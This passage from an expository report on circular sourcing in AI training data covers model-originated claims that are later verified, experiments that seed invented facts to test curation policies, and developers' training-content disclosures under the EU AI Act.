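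Counting roots only partly answers this objection. If the BBC took the watch's wrong release year from Wikipedia, the root is an anonymous edit, and the BBC's reputation shouldn't matter. But the BBC didn't name its source, so a pipeline could infer the link only from the dates. If it misses the link, it will count the BBC's article as a separate root, and the BBC's good rating will make the wrong year more credible. A developer who uses ratings should therefore give a reputable outlet's unsourced details less weight than its first-hand reporting.

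### True claims that began with a model

Some model-generated claims are true, and people have good reasons to believe them. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed the proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The theorem states, roughly, that no reasonably short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a function of a matrix, when the matrix is large. Both proofs have a version for Lean, a program that checks every step mechanically.

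A filter against model-originated claims would delete this theorem, and a rule that gives all model output a likelihood ratio of 1 would treat it as a guess. Independent verification therefore has to be able to replace a human origin, with the check counting as the root in the formula. If a proof checker passes a correct proof every time and a faulty one once in a million, a pass has a likelihood ratio of a million, whoever wrote the proof. Four hundred news stories about the proof would add no further evidence. The main remaining doubt is whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by VP ≠ VNP, which people can settle by reading it.

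The same principle covers ordinary facts. If a chatbot gives 1932 as the bridge's date and a reporter confirms it in the city archive, the archive is the root and the claim no longer depends on the chatbot. Agreement from a second chatbot isn't verification, because models share many errors. A page saying that somebody verified the claim isn't enough either, since a chatbot can write that sentence. The pipeline needs the archive reference, the measurement data or the proof file. Mathematics is an unusually easy case because the pipeline can check a Lean proof by rerunning the file.

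### Testing a policy

A developer could test a policy in two stages, first checking whether the pipeline detects circular sourcing and then whether acting on those detections improves the model.

Documented cases of citogenesis can serve as labeled examples for testing the first stage. Given the archived pages about the Brazilian aardvark, the Casio watch or Dave Gorman's hitchhike, the pipeline should trace each case to a single Wikipedia edit. The test also needs true claims that spread in a similar way, such as a news agency report that hundreds of sites repeated. Otherwise, a pipeline that flagged every claim as circular would get a perfect score.

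These cases have drawbacks as a test. There are few of them, so if a pipeline solved 32 out of 40, its real success rate could be from about 65% to 90%. The sample includes only cases that somebody has already solved, so it is easier than average. The famous cases also appear in language models' training data, so a model may identify the aardvark claim without tracing anything. People made up most of these claims, which may spread differently from claims a chatbot generates.

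For the second stage, researchers can seed invented claims in a small training run, and several groups have already built the necessary components. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* used 2,048 invented facts, such as a company that sells silver-plated bicycles, and wrote varied documents about each. Without the documents, models answered questions about these facts at about chance level, so any accuracy above chance came from the seeding.

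*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a careful way to isolate the effect. The researchers repeated the official mid-training of OLMo 2 1B, a second stage of 50 billion tokens, with the same data in the same order except for the documents they inserted. They divided documents into matched pairs and tossed a coin to decide which of each pair to insert. The control was the officially released model, which was trained without the inserted documents.

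Testing source weights need not be very expensive, because several experiments can share a training run. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, ran ten experiments in one training run of 210 billion tokens with models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. Together the experiments changed 1.8% of the tokens, and a separate check found negligible interference between them. In one experiment, a program measured how well the model knew certain invented facts every 1,000 steps and adjusted how often they appeared, but the model still answered only 25% of the questions about them correctly. A small model may therefore learn so few claims of any kind that every weighting policy looks harmless.

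A test of circular sourcing would need several kinds of claims about a fictional town, with a master list of what is true there:

| Seeded claims | Pages | What a good policy achieves |
|---|---|---|
| False, invented by a chatbot | Many, reworded | The model doesn't learn them |
| True, from one reporter | Many, reworded | The model learns them |
| True, from three separate records | 3 | The model learns them better than without the policy |
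| True and rare, from one record | 1 to 10 | The model learns them no worse than without the policy |
| True, from a model, with a check attached | A few | The pipeline keeps them |

The comparison between the first two rows matters most, because those pages differ only in where the claim began. The researchers would have to give the pages the dates, links and gaps that real pages have, and add them before curation so that the pipeline could catch them. The seeding experiments above bypass curation by adding their documents directly to the training data.

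They would then train the same model on the uncurated text, on the output of each policy, and on text with an equal amount removed at random. Comparing against the last version would show whether a policy does better than simply shrinking the corpus. With 500 claims of each kind, the test could reliably detect a difference of about nine percentage points in the share learned; with 2,000 of each, it could detect about four and a half points. Tests of labels should use models with at least a billion parameters, since Krasheninnikov and colleagues saw little effect in smaller ones.

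Evaluations have to report both kinds of error. Suppose a policy reduces the share of 1,000 false claims that the model learns from 60% to 20%, but also reduces the share of 5,000 rare true claims from 50% to 40%. The model then learns 400 fewer false claims and 500 fewer true ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the model is for, and reporting only the first number would hide the tradeoff. *FictionalQA* (2025) shows one way to check for wider damage. It mixed 5% fictional text into each batch while tracking the model's loss on the answers to real trivia questions.

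The invented claims should be harmless. *Misinformation Without Triggers* used false claims written for the study, avoided real people, and marked an invented claim about a real place as fabricated wherever it appeared. The seeded pages should also stay off the open web, where a crawler could collect them and start the loop the experiment was meant to study.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders can judge a developer's choice of sources only if the developer describes it. Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary must list the large public datasets, name the crawlers and the collection period, describe any synthetic data, and give the top 10% of domains scraped. For small and medium-sized companies, the list covers the top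 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The Commission has been able to enforce this requirement since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Compliance is patchy. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, developed a method for grading the summaries, and the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin keeps the grades up to date. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries and 46 models that seem to need one but have none. It had graded 64 of the summaries by early December 2026:

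| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

In August, the AI Accountability Lab reported that none of the providers behind the 39 public summaries it had found had named the specific websites they crawled, although the template asks for them. Most also didn't say which version of Common Crawl they had used (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Without the version, outsiders can't tell how much of the text predates chatbots.

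Readers learn little about sources from the individual summaries. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) describes the crawled sites by type, such as technical documentation, open-source software and math sites. It dates the collection to March 2024 to July 2026, so its crawlers fetched all of this material after ChatGPT's release, though many of the pages may be older. The AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* notes that Anthropic's summary names no dataset except Common Crawl and doesn't list the models that generated the synthetic data. OpenAI describes the private data it obtained from third parties for GPT-6 Astra only as "spanning a diverse set of domains and contexts".

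Even a complete summary would leave out how often the developer sampled each source and whether anyone checked where claims came from, because the Commission's template doesn't include either. The Commission designed the template mainly for copyright holders and others with legal rights in the data.

Open-data releases reveal far more. The Olmo 3 report gives document counts for each stage of filtering. FineWeb-Edu, the dataset used in both URL studies, includes an address and a quality score for every page. The score comes from a classifier trained on a language model's ratings of the educational value of more than 400,000 pages, on a scale from 0 to 5. The dataset keeps only pages that score at least 3. Outsiders can therefore see why a page was included and test how a different rule would change the selection of published pages.
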